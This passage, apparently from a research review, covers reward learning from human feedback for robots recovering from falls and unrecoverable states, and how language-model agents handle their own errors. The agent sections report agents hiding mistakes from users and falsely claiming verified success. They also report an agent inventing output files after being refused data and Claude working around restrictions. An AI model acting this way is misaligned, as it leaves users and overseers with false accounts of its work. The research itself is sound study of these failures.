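The flat scores needn't be permanent either, because later comparisons can raise the score of a half-upright robot if any of the clips show one. The nine tasks included quadruped walking, where SDP did no significant harm even though the robot has to right itself first. Applying the shortcut to every recording of a failed attempt is more dangerous. Muslimani and Taylor intend it for data in which *every* step is close to the lowest reward. A recording in which the robot falls and then gets up doesn't meet that condition, and labelling it this way would train the reward model to give getting up the lowest score.

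### Repairing a reward instead of learning it

A designer who can write a rough reward for getting up, with terms for height and posture like those of He and colleagues, already has a ranking of fallen positions. Human comparisons then only need to correct its mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a way to do this:

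repaired reward = designer's reward + g,

where g is a correction that a neural network learns from comparisons. In each round, a policy trains on the current version of the reward. People then compare its runs with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller.

The correction, g, has to fit people's answers, but two penalties keep it small. If the designer's reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the penalties push g toward zero for both. If it ranks them wrongly, they push g toward zero only for the run people preferred, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the rejected run. Both penalties fade over time, in case the designer's reward was wrong in some other way.

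The researchers tested the method on four simulated problems: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes. On all four, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. A program rather than a person gave the answers, and each result is an average of three runs.

This approach asks overseers about what the policy does now, as Hu and colleagues recommend, and relies on the designer's formula in states that nobody has asked about. It works best if the formula's main fault is rewarding something it shouldn't. But a reward for getting up could also undervalue good behavior. If it rewards height, for example, it scores the G1 humanoid too low while its torso tilts down on the way to standing. The correction then has to raise the score, which the penalties discourage until they fade. The method may still work, since it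 outperformed the alternatives in insulin dosing, where the designer's reward also undervalued good treatment.

### Splitting the questions

Early in training, asking about current behaviour conflicts little with asking about failures, because an unskilled robot falls all the time. The conflict begins once the robot walks well. If it will only ever start upright on level ground, Hu and colleagues are probably right, and questions about what it does on the floor are mostly wasted. If people will bump into it or it has to cross ice, it will end up in positions that its current clips don't show, much like the agent that started in the wrong corner.

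Starting practice episodes on the floor can remove much of the conflict. Researchers who train humanoids to recover from falls already start many episodes this way. If an agent trained on human feedback also practised there, falls would become part of its current behaviour, and the argument for asking about current behaviour would apply to them too. The robot could also learn from the answers straight away, whereas a policy that never practises on the floor gains nothing from a better reward there.

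The system would still have to reserve some questions for falls, since random pairs of clips would mostly show walking. *PrefO2O* (2026) has a mechanism that could do this. It separates familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones by how badly a neural network reconstructs them, then samples from both groups in proportions set by a schedule. The share reserved for falls could start near zero, when ordinary clips contain plenty of them, and rise as the robot becomes more skilled.

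Results from Hu and colleagues suggest how much return an agent would lose if some comparisons were reserved for falls. Cutting the number of comparisons from 100 to 60 lowered QPA's return from 803 to 672 on the walker and from 653 to 529 on the cheetah. If the loss is proportional, giving up 10 of the 100 would lower the return by a little over 30 points on either task, or 4 to 5%. This estimate is crude, because individual runs varied by much more than that. In a run of 700 comparisons, reserving a tenth would provide 70 pairs in which both robots have fallen, whereas random selection might provide none.

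### Two attempts from the same fall

Those 70 questions would be most useful if both clips in a pair started from the same failed state. Whenever the robot fell, the simulator could save its position and speed, and later load that state twice for two different attempts to get up. The positions would come from real falls, so they would look plausible, which was important in Car Racing.

When A and B start from the same pose, any score that depends only on that pose cancels out in R(A) − R(B). Such comparisons should also need less coverage, as Zhan and colleagues proved for actions compared in the same state.

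The two attempts have to differ visibly, or people will skip the pair or call a tie. Two runs of the same policy may look too similar, so it might be better to compare the current policy with an older one or with the maker's own getting-up routine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and error-free answers of a certain kind, their repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that all runs begin in the same state. If that state were a fall, the guarantee would apply to recovering from it.

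The clips also have to be long enough to show whether an attempt is making progress. The G1 needs about six seconds to stand up. With clips of that length, each comparison would take perhaps 12 to 20 seconds, and all 70 would take 14 to 23 minutes.

People would need instructions for comparing two robots when neither manages to stand. Height is a poor guide, so it would be better to ask which robot is closer to being able to stand. Their answers would rank the positions between lying and standing. Pairs in which only one robot gets up would connect the scores for these positions to the scores for walking.

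Nobody can recreate a physical robot's fall exactly, but a person could lay the robot down in roughly the same pose for each attempt. If every attempt from a given fall fails in the same way, it would make more sense to ask people whether the robot can recover at all.

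## Recognising unrecoverable states, avoiding them and calling for help

People's preference between two clips doesn't show whether a robot can recover. Suppose a robot arm holds a cup in one clip and has dropped it in the other. People will prefer the first clip wherever the cup landed. But the robot should try again if the cup is on the table, where the arm can pick it up, and ask for help if it's on the floor, where only a person can.

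### Two different labels

People who compare two clips are ranking two pieces of behaviour. To judge whether a single state is recoverable, they must instead decide whether any possible policy could get the robot back from it.

The two answers can disagree in either direction. A robot lying on its back in an open room is in a bad state but can often recover. A robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette can't restore them, but it is doing its job. (The omelette comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.)

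Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, judges recoverability by reward, because an irreversible change can be harmless, like mixing cream into coffee. Dai calls an environment recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. By this test, a broken cup doesn't matter to a robot with plenty of spares. However, the test needs a reward that is accurate in the states that follow a failure. If the reward is learned from clips, its errors about fallen states would carry over into the judgment of whether the robot can recover, so it is safer to ask people to label recoverability separately.

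### Repeated failure as a sign

Leave No Trace gets its label without asking a person. It has a reset policy, also called the backward policy, that returns the robot to the start, and it estimates how well this policy would do after each possible action. If a successful return earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back. When the estimate is too low for an action the forward policy proposes, the system blocks the action and hands control to the reset policy.

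Some mistakes get through, especially early in training. If the reset policy then fails N times in a row, the system treats the state as unrecoverable and requests a manual reset. Eysenbach and colleagues call repeated failure a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for an unrecoverable state, because the reset policy can also fail in a recoverable one.

Suppose a weak reset policy gets a fallen robot up in 30% of attempts, and the system declares a fall unrecoverable after N failed attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it wrongly does so is 70% with N = 1, 24% with N = 4 and 3% with N = 10. If the policy always fails for the same reason, raising N doesn't help. A system that used the maker's routine as its reset policy would wrongly declare the G1 humanoid unrecoverable whenever it lay face down.

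More attempts also take time. In one simulated task, an arm had to push a puck and could knock it out of reach. With one attempt (N = 1), the method needed 64% fewer manual resets than training with a reset after every episode. Raising N to 4 cut resets by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by up to a quarter, since the arm learns nothing while the puck is out of reach. For a cheetah running along a cliff, extra attempts nearly eliminated manual resets without lowering the reward.

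Setting the threshold for blocking an action involves a similar choice. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 prevented 78% of the manual resets without slowing learning. But when the system blocked an action if *any* member of an ensemble gave a low estimate, high thresholds kept the agent from solving the task. Blocking can also preserve a mistaken low estimate, because the reset policy gets no practice in the states that the blocked actions would lead to. Eysenbach and colleagues expect the permitted region to grow as the reset policy improves.

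### Ten questions for 1,024 steps

In PAINT, the method Xie and colleagues propose, an overseer labels states as recoverable or unrecoverable. Few labels are needed because each run has at most one boundary between the two, which a binary search can find. If a robot could return from a later state, it could also return from any earlier one by passing through the later one, so every state after an unrecoverable state is also unrecoverable.

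In a run of 1,024 states that begins in a recoverable one, the arm might knock an object off the table at step 701. The overseer first judges state 513, which is recoverable, so the boundary can't be in the first half. State 769 is unrecoverable, which leaves states 513 to 768. The overseer then judges states 641, 705, 673, 689, 697, 701, 699 and 700. Each judgement halves the remaining range, and the tenth identifies state 700 as the last recoverable one. A run of 100,000 states would need 17 judgements.

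But one wrong answer can spoil many labels. If the overseer mistakenly calls state 513 unrecoverable, the search ends at 512 and mislabels 188 recoverable states. Xie and colleagues tested noisy labels in a simulated maze with trenches that the agent can't leave. To reduce the damage, they asked for labels on ten neighbouring states at a time and took the majority answer. The agent still succeeded 60% of the time when 20% of labels inside the trenches were wrong, and 80% of the time when the errors were in the areas next to the trenches.

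PAINT trains a classifier on human labels to estimate the probability that a state is recoverable. If the estimate drops below 0.5, the robot requests help. The person who comes to reset it also labels the latest run, so nobody has to watch the training continuously.

The labels also change the reward. In an unrecoverable state, PAINT replaces the task's reward with R_min − ε, where R_min is the lowest reward the task can give and ε is a small margin. The robot can't leave such a state by itself, so the discounted total is

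(R_min − ε)/(1 − γ).

With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to −10. A robot that stays in recoverable states gets a return of at least 0.

This avoids the problem that early termination causes when nobody has chosen a value for the ending. Adding a constant to every reward also shifts R_min, so the fixed value shifts with the others. The reward model also doesn't need to score unrecoverable states. But a learned reward has no natural minimum, so the designer would have to impose one, for example by mapping the scores to a bounded range as PEBBLE does. The value of a fall from which the robot *can* recover would still depend on the learned scores.

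### What PAINT saved, and its errors

In the maze, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 visited states, or 1.6%. It used 80 resets to learn to place a mug and 124 to learn to insert a peg, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many, and PAINT's requests became rarer as training went on.

These labels came from the simulator, where the correct answer is available. In the mug task, the agent also started with 1,000 examples of unrecoverable states, about as many as the 1,021 labels it later requested. In a running task, a simulated cheetah counted as unrecoverable once it had flipped onto its back. That label depended only on the angle of its body, not on whether some policy could turn it over. A human overseer could easily assume that a humanoid on its back is unrecoverable too.

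When the classifier predicted that the maze agent was trapped, the agent took random actions for the rest of the episode. Without this step it learned less efficiently. Xie and colleagues explain that the random actions added more, and more varied, unrecoverable states to the classifier's data. Data that covers failed states therefore helps in recognising them as well as in scoring them. In the manipulation tasks, the arm made 300 random movements before each reset. These movements are harmless in a simulator, but with a real arm they could make a small accident much worse.

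If unrecoverable states first appear late in training, the classifier has no examples of them and may classify them as recoverable. Xie and colleagues call these errors false positives, because "recoverable" is the positive answer, and admit that such errors would significantly delay the next request for help.

In the maze, the classifier made the opposite error and marked every region away from the path to the goal as unrecoverable, including places the agent could have left. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the agent from exploring irrelevant areas, but it hinders recovery, since an agent pushed off the path would ask for help when it could have walked back.

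They also prove a limit on how much such errors can cost. The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the classifier's largest error in any state. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0, this is 20,000δ, while a perfect policy earns at most 100. The guarantee therefore has no force unless δ is below 0.005, and a single badly misjudged state is enough to exceed that.

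Asking for labels only in states where the classifier was unsure cut the number needed in the maze to under 100, with similar success. But this leaves confident mistakes uncorrected, and the classifier could well make one when a new kind of failure resembles normal operation.

### Judging reversibility from the order of events

Some methods detect irreversible changes without labels. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a network to tell which of two observations from the same run came first. A vase is always whole before it is broken, so the network can order those two observations confidently, which suggests that the change is irreversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) uses a related idea, a learned score that rises as time passes.

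An agent learned to balance a pole for the full 200 steps when its only reward was a penalty for changes that seemed hard to reverse. The same penalty helped an agent solve all 1,000 test levels of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which one bad push of a box can make a level impossible to finish.

The order of events depends on the policy, though. If a robot never gets up, standing always comes before lying down in its data, just as the whole vase comes before the broken one. Grinsztajn and colleagues distinguish the chance of undoing an action under the *current* policy from the highest chance under *any* policy, and their estimate reflects the first. To connect it to the second, they assume that the policy takes every action with probability at least ρ. An action that some policy can undo with certainty within K steps then has a reversibility score of at least ρᴷ/2.

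One Sokoban position in the paper takes at least 17 moves to undo. With four equally likely moves, ρ is 0.25 and the guaranteed score is less than one in a billion, which no network could distinguish from zero. The method therefore relies on the network generalising from easier cases. The network seems to do this in Sokoban, where Grinsztajn and colleagues report that its estimates were highly accurate.

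Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object in *Learning to Undo* that the method can mislabel reversible changes as irreversible if the agent's behaviour varies too little, and that comparing only observations close together in time misses changes that take many steps to undo. The second problem would affect a humanoid such as the G1, which needs about 120 steps to get up, at 20 steps per second. When Xie and colleagues tested the method against PAINT, they compared observations at most 10 steps apart. The method needed significantly more resets than PAINT on the two manipulation tasks.

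Their own alternative counts how often the agent returns to the same state within K steps. This works in a small grid, but a physical robot practically never returns to exactly the same joint angles, and the count still describes only the current policy. In one grid task, their full method reduced falls from a cliff by more than 99.8%. However, the method also puts the agent back where it was after a bad move, and an agent that can undo any step has no unrecoverable states to recognise. They found in tests that this undoing of bad moves was the critical component.

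### How close a humanoid is to falling

For walking robots, physics provides a measure that doesn't depend on past behaviour. The *capture point* is the place where a robot would have to step to stop itself from falling. In a simplified model of the body, it is

position + velocity / √(g/h),

where position and velocity are those of the centre of mass along the ground, h is its height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass 0.9 metres up and moving forward at 1 metre per second, the capture point is 30 centimetres ahead. If that is beyond the robot's feet, it has to take a step or support itself some other way.

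*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* uses this measure during training, together with the robot's momentum and the motion of its centre of mass. The resulting policy got a simulated H1-2 humanoid upright in 93.4% of 10,000 trials. In most failures, the robot got stuck in a position from which it couldn't stand up in the time available. A version trained without these measures never got up, but the researchers had also removed its training curriculum, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. The physical robot got up in all 10 trials, although in three of them its joints shook afterwards and the operators stepped in.

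These measures are most informative before a fall. If a robot lies motionless under a table, its velocity is zero and its capture point is directly below its centre of mass, whether the table is light or bolted to the floor. The paper uses the measures to guide learning and doesn't test whether they can identify an unrecoverable fall.

### One penalty for every disaster

PAINT's fixed value gives the robot a reason to avoid unrecoverable states but no guidance once it is in one. Suppose a robot has broken a cup that it can't replace. With the numbers above, lying still and sweeping the rest of the dishes off the shelf are both worth −10, so what the robot does next depends on incidental details of its training. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in Leave No Trace, which treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed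 out of reach. They suggest a separate penalty for each type of reset but don't test it.

Krakovna and colleagues object that if a penalty for side effects depends only on whether the agent can return to an earlier state, the agent is penalised as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In one of their grid worlds, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner traps it for good, while pushing it to the side leaves it movable. Neither push can be undone exactly, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both therefore get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and traps the box.

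Their alternative, *relative reachability*, measures how many possible states an action puts out of reach. A room with ten vases, each whole or broken, has 1,024 possible states. Breaking the first vase rules out half of them, for a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. The agent now always has a reason to spare the next vase, but that reason becomes very weak after a few breakages, when an out-of-control robot most needs it.

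*Attainable utility*, which they also test, measures how much an action changes the reward the agent could earn on a set of other tasks. If each vase has its own task that rewards keeping it whole, all ten breakages receive the same penalty. The measure works this well only because someone chose suitable tasks.

The result also depends on what the agent's behaviour is compared with. If the penalty compares the present with the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop a person from eating lunch, because eating is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step. A fallen robot is then penalised for causing further damage but not for lying still.

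### Stopping, calling and choosing what is left

Stopping is a sensible default for a robot lying on the floor, but it can be dangerous in the middle of a stride or while the robot is holding a pan over a flame. If the robot has knocked over a candle, doing nothing lets the fire spread. Relative reachability does not reward putting the fire out, and attainable utility can penalise doing so, because it counts any change from what would have happened otherwise. A robot therefore also needs an incentive to limit harm already under way.

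If the policy itself decides when to call for help, its reward can lead it to call too often or never. Suppose again that walking earns 1 per step and everything else 0, with γ = 0.995, so that getting up is worth about 110. If a call put the robot back on its feet at once, it would be worth 200 minus the penalty for calling. The robot would call even when it could get up by itself if the penalty were below 90, and would never call if the penalty were above 200.

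Delay makes this worse. If the person takes a minute, or 1,200 steps, to arrive, the walking that follows is worth only 0.5 when the fallen robot decides whether to call, so almost any penalty for calling would stop it. PAINT avoids both problems by calling whenever the classifier's estimate is low enough and giving the robot no credit for what happens after the reset. The policy can't learn to withhold the call, whereas language-model agents sometimes don't report their errors.

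In *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, Nguyen and Cheng (2023) likewise give the agent no reward for the rest of an episode after a reset, so it can't gain by causing one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of resets grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes need about twice as many resets. One assumption is that some policy can avoid resets from every starting state. The agent doesn't have to know which states require a reset, but someone or something must still notice when it has reached one.

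While the robot waits for help, "which clip is better?" becomes the right question again. People can easily see that lying still is better than kicking at a glass door. If both clips began in the same unrecoverable state, the answers could train a harm score h, which is never below zero. Each step in an unrecoverable state would then earn

R_min − ε − h

instead of R_min − ε. Neither Leave No Trace nor PAINT includes such a term.

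Adding the harm score h would weaken one of PAINT's guarantees. Xie and colleagues prove that, when actions have predictable results, any action leading to a recoverable state has a higher value than any action leading to an unrecoverable one, whatever the robot does afterwards. With h included, this holds only if h always stays below ε(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 1% of ε when γ is 0.99. A larger h could make the robot choose a harmless unrecoverable state to avoid the risk of a harmful one.

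That may be an improvement. Suppose a robot is about to fall into a ditch it can't climb out of and can save itself only by grabbing a passer-by. Under the fixed penalty, grabbing the person is always the better choice, because it keeps the robot in a recoverable state. Most people would rather pull the robot out of the ditch than have it grab someone.

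## Language-model agents after an error

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to look up a customer or change a setting, and receives each tool's reply as text. Its post-failure states are not physical falls but conditions such as a wrong setting, a missing file or a duplicate payment. If an agent working for a phone company turns on roaming for the wrong line, roaming stays on until somebody turns it off.

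Software agents can get stuck too. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors and self-recovery, describes an agent that has identified one product as over budget and another as meeting every requirement, but keeps switching between their pages. An agent can also reach a state it can't recover from without outside help, such as when it lacks the access token for a data service. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, note that an agent may be unable to undo deleting a record, submitting a form or triggering a payment.

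Many of these states give no sign that anything is wrong. A robot's sensors register that it is lying down, but a language-model agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message. The agent has to work out from the conversation that it made a mistake.

### Reporting an error and repairing it

Most tests of recovery inject a fault, for example by making a tool fail. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) instead collected mistakes that agents had made on their own. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks in three simulated settings: customer service for a phone company and a bank, scripted requests to various applications, and personal apps. A program replayed the 4,568 attempts and flagged changes that departed from the reference solution. The researchers selected 129 errors from 1,886 candidates.

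For each error, they restored the state just after the mistake and had 12 models continue from there. They tested each model with four levels of help: no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, and a repair plan. The plan described what the action had changed, a verified way to undo it if there was one, and when to involve the user.

A run counts as a *correction* if the error is gone at the end. A *complete recovery* also requires finishing the task without damaging anything else and, where there is a user, telling the user about the error. These are the results for four of the models and for all 12 together:

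| Model | Corrected, no help | Corrected, told the location | Corrected, with a plan | Complete recovery, with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21% | 27% | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 14% | 3% |
| All 12 models | 2% | 2% | 11% | 5% |

(The two GPT models did not run in the personal-app setting, where recovery was especially rare.)

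Dokme and colleagues proved from the program's code that 15 of these errors were impossible to correct. Such proof is sometimes possible with software, whereas no number of failed attempts proves that a robot's state is unrecoverable. They demonstrated fixes for 57 other errors by carrying them out, and couldn't settle the remaining 57. Even on the fixable errors in the first two settings, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan, and six of the 12 models completed fewer than 10%.

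Agents seldom told the user what had happened. On the 18 fixable customer-service errors, GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the error in 74% of its runs without a plan. No other model mentioned it in more than 6% of runs, even when the researchers had told it where the error was. A model may have noticed an error without mentioning it, since the benchmark counts only what the model writes to the user.

Agents that reported an error also did not always fix it. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 11 of the 18 runs and corrected it in none. Llama-3.3-70B corrected the error in 10 of the 18 but completed no recovery, because it left the user's request unfinished every time.

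An agent can pass the usual test of success without correcting an earlier error. In the personal-app setting, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original task's test left the error in place, and in some of those the user had still paid twice.

The researchers also looked for the point when an error became impossible to correct, which is similar to the boundary that PAINT's overseer searches for. They could locate it exactly in nine of 30 runs. In all nine, it was the mistaken action itself, so only preventing the error could have helped. Another 14 errors could still be corrected at the end of the run.

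The study has one run for each combination of error, model and level of help. In most runs, the model inherited another model's mistake, which may be easier or harder to spot than its own.

### Robots directed by language models

Language models can also control robots by looking at camera images and writing movement commands. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task has a hidden trap that makes the obvious approach fail, such as a transparent lid on the box the arm has to fill.

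The best models were good at correcting their own errors. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50% of cases, and in 87% of those successes it had made an error and corrected it.

They did much worse when they undid a step that they had already completed, for example by knocking blocks off their marks while closing a lid. On the 13 tasks that recorded such steps, this happened in 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts and about half of GPT-6 Astra's. Depending on the model, agents restored all the lost progress in only 10% to 32% of the affected attempts. The logs show that once an agent had ticked off a step in its plan, it seldom checked that step again. (Robot reward models also miss many setbacks when they score videos.)

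On two tasks where failure is hard to see, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. The agent had inspected the scene after releasing the last object in only 14% of these false claims. In one attempt, Opus 5.5 lowered a cube until the arm stalled, concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box, and let go. It later reported that it had verified the cubes' positions, although both cubes were on top of the lid.

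More checking would not have been enough for most of these traps. Opus 5.5's success rate rose from 0% to 13% when the researchers told it to verify every goal. It succeeded 88% of the time when they told it the hidden cause.

Checking did seem to help with undone steps. When the researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol written instructions that included rechecking all earlier steps after finishing a new one, the share of attempts in which it restored its lost progress rose from 25% to 60%. It could already restore those steps but usually didn't. Tao and colleagues similarly got stalled kitchen robots moving with a better instruction.

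### What the agent sees after a failure

Agents respond to error messages much more reliably than to wrong results. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models on them. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so the real gap is larger than it looks. Asking a pair of models to check each result made no measurable difference.

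The same error can also lead to different actions depending on where it appears in the conversation. In Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), *Same Error, Different Recovery*, the right response to a temporary failure was to repeat the call. When the error was in the tool's reply, five of six models did this in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note next to the user's request, the same five models nearly always acted correctly.

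Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent tasks that required data from a service that refused access. The agent ran six tasks with each of two models. With no note added after the failed call, it still wrote a result file, with invented contents, in five of the 12 runs, two with one model and three with the other. With a note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file.

Twelve runs on the same six tasks are too few to reliably estimate how often agents invent results. The note also said that retrying couldn't work and that the agent should tell the user, so the agent no longer had to judge the situation itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites, where Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

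The record of a failed call sometimes makes a language model more likely to repeat that call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect in six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible calls, their probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the failed attempt to 0.54 after it.

To find out why, Gumaan compared the real error message with a neutral reply that confirmed the call without saying how it went. Write P for the probability that the model writes the same call again. Then

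ln P(after error) − ln P(before) = [ln P(after neutral reply) − ln P(before)] + [ln P(after error) − ln P(after neutral reply)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the call's text in the conversation, and the second is the effect of learning that the call failed. The first accounted for 83% of the increase, so the models were mostly copying text that was already there. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, but telling the models not to repeat the call didn't reduce it.

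Larger models seem to copy less. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of cases after a fault, but they usually changed something in the call. They made three identical calls in a row in under 2% of cases. The models in Woo and colleagues' study, most of which had at least 7 billion parameters, often failed to repeat a call when they should have.

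### Does missing feedback explain it?

Developers train many language models partly on human comparisons of their answers. If those comparisons rarely include an agent that is halfway through repairing a mistake, the reward model has to extrapolate there, as it does for a robot halfway up from the floor. The results fit this explanation reasonably well. Agents cope with explicit error messages, which are presumably common in training because tools often fail, but cope badly with silent mistakes, which a person reading the conversation would easily overlook.

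But these studies measured the models' behaviour without examining their training data or reward models, and at least three other explanations predict much the same behaviour.

One explanation is that the agents lack information. This fits the traps in LEAF well. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues restarted agents after failed attempts on the hardest traps, telling them the hidden cause raised Opus 5.5's recovery rate from 43% to 93% and GPT-6 Astra's from 29% to 71%. A better reward model wouldn't make a hidden cause, such as a transparent lid, easier to see. The explanation fits SecondChance less well, because most models there did no better after learning which action was wrong. For 18 of the errors, models were also given the exact calls that would undo the damage. Compared with giving them a plan, this raised corrections by 14 percentage points but complete recoveries by only about 3, which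 could be chance.

Copying from the conversation could explain why some agents build on a mistake. In SecondChance, gpt-oss-20b often made further changes to the same account or line after the error, such as turning on roaming for the wrong line again. But copying can't explain why agents say nothing to the user, and the direct evidence for copying comes from very small models.

The third explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that human raters, benchmarks and product metrics all favor confident answers that complete the task. An agent that correctly guesses a missing detail scores as well as one that checked, while an agent that stops to ask may run out of steps. For example, in SecondChance, GPT-6.1 Sol's complete recoveries in customer service took a median of 15 calls when a plan told it to ask the user first, compared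 with 11 when it knew only where the error was and mostly fixed it before mentioning it.

This explanation is easy to confuse with missing feedback, but it calls for a different remedy. Adding comparisons of failed states should help if the feedback lacks them, but more comparisons of the same kind will make matters worse if raters see those states and prefer the agent that claims success. The evidence for this preference comes mostly from chat answers, though, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian don't test whether the preference causes agents to hide or ignore their errors.

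(For robots, PAINT avoids part of this problem because a classifier decides when to call for help. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose something similar for software, with checks outside the model that block an action until its preconditions are met. In their preliminary tests, these blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions but also got in the way of some authorised ones.)

### Training runs that would separate the explanations

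*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing experiment. It trains a 9-billion-parameter agent to work in a computer's command line. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts every attempt from a clean state. *ReTerm* also saves the computer's state after some failed attempts and has the agent try repeatedly to finish the task from there. In each update, eight groups of 16 attempts start from a clean state and two groups start from a failure.

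The agent solved 20.2% of a standard set of command-line tasks before any of this training, 28.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 34.8% with the added practice from failures. It also recovered more often from all five kinds of error the researchers distinguished, although its recovery rate for four of them was still 32% or lower.

So practice in failed states helps language-model agents too. But a program checked whether each task was done, so the reward was correct wherever the agent started. As with the humanoids that learned to get up, the result doesn't show whether this practice would help if the reward were learned from human feedback.

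An easy first step would be to test a reward model directly. SecondChance contains 5,760 runs with known outcomes, many of which start from the same error. The test could pair a run that repaired the damage with one that ignored it and compare their scores. If the run that ignored the damage scored higher, this could mean either that raters had rewarded such behaviour after errors or that the model was extrapolating from ordinary conversations, where a confident ending usually deserves the higher score.

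To tell these apart, researchers would have to train several agents from the same starting model, with the same number of human comparisons. Two things would vary: whether some comparisons show two ways of continuing from the same error, and whether raters see only the agent's messages or also a list of what it changed. The two explanations predict different results:

| What people compare | What they see | Recovery if coverage is the problem | Recovery if apparent completion is the problem |
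|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | Messages | Poor | Poor |
| Ordinary runs and continuations from errors | Messages | Better | No better, or worse |
| Ordinary runs | Messages and changes | Poor | Better |
| Ordinary runs and continuations from errors | Messages and changes | Better | Better |

All four agents would need the same amount of practice from failed states. Otherwise the benefit of practice, which ReTerm has shown, would look like the benefit of a better reward. A fifth agent, rewarded by a program that checks both the task and the repair, would show how much recovery is possible when the reward is correct.

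If training begins with example runs, they should not teach the agent to repeat mistakes. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) keeps the failed action and its error message visible in the example but trains the agent only on what comes next. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) uses the same technique and reports better results on one of its measures than training on error-free examples alone.

The remaining two explanations can be checked using only extra tests of the finished agents. Each agent would face new errors with and without being told the cause, and with the failed call either quoted in full or described. If all the agents recovered equally well once they knew the cause, the main problem would be missing information. If describing the call instead of quoting it helped them all by a similar amount, copying would be at least part of the problem.
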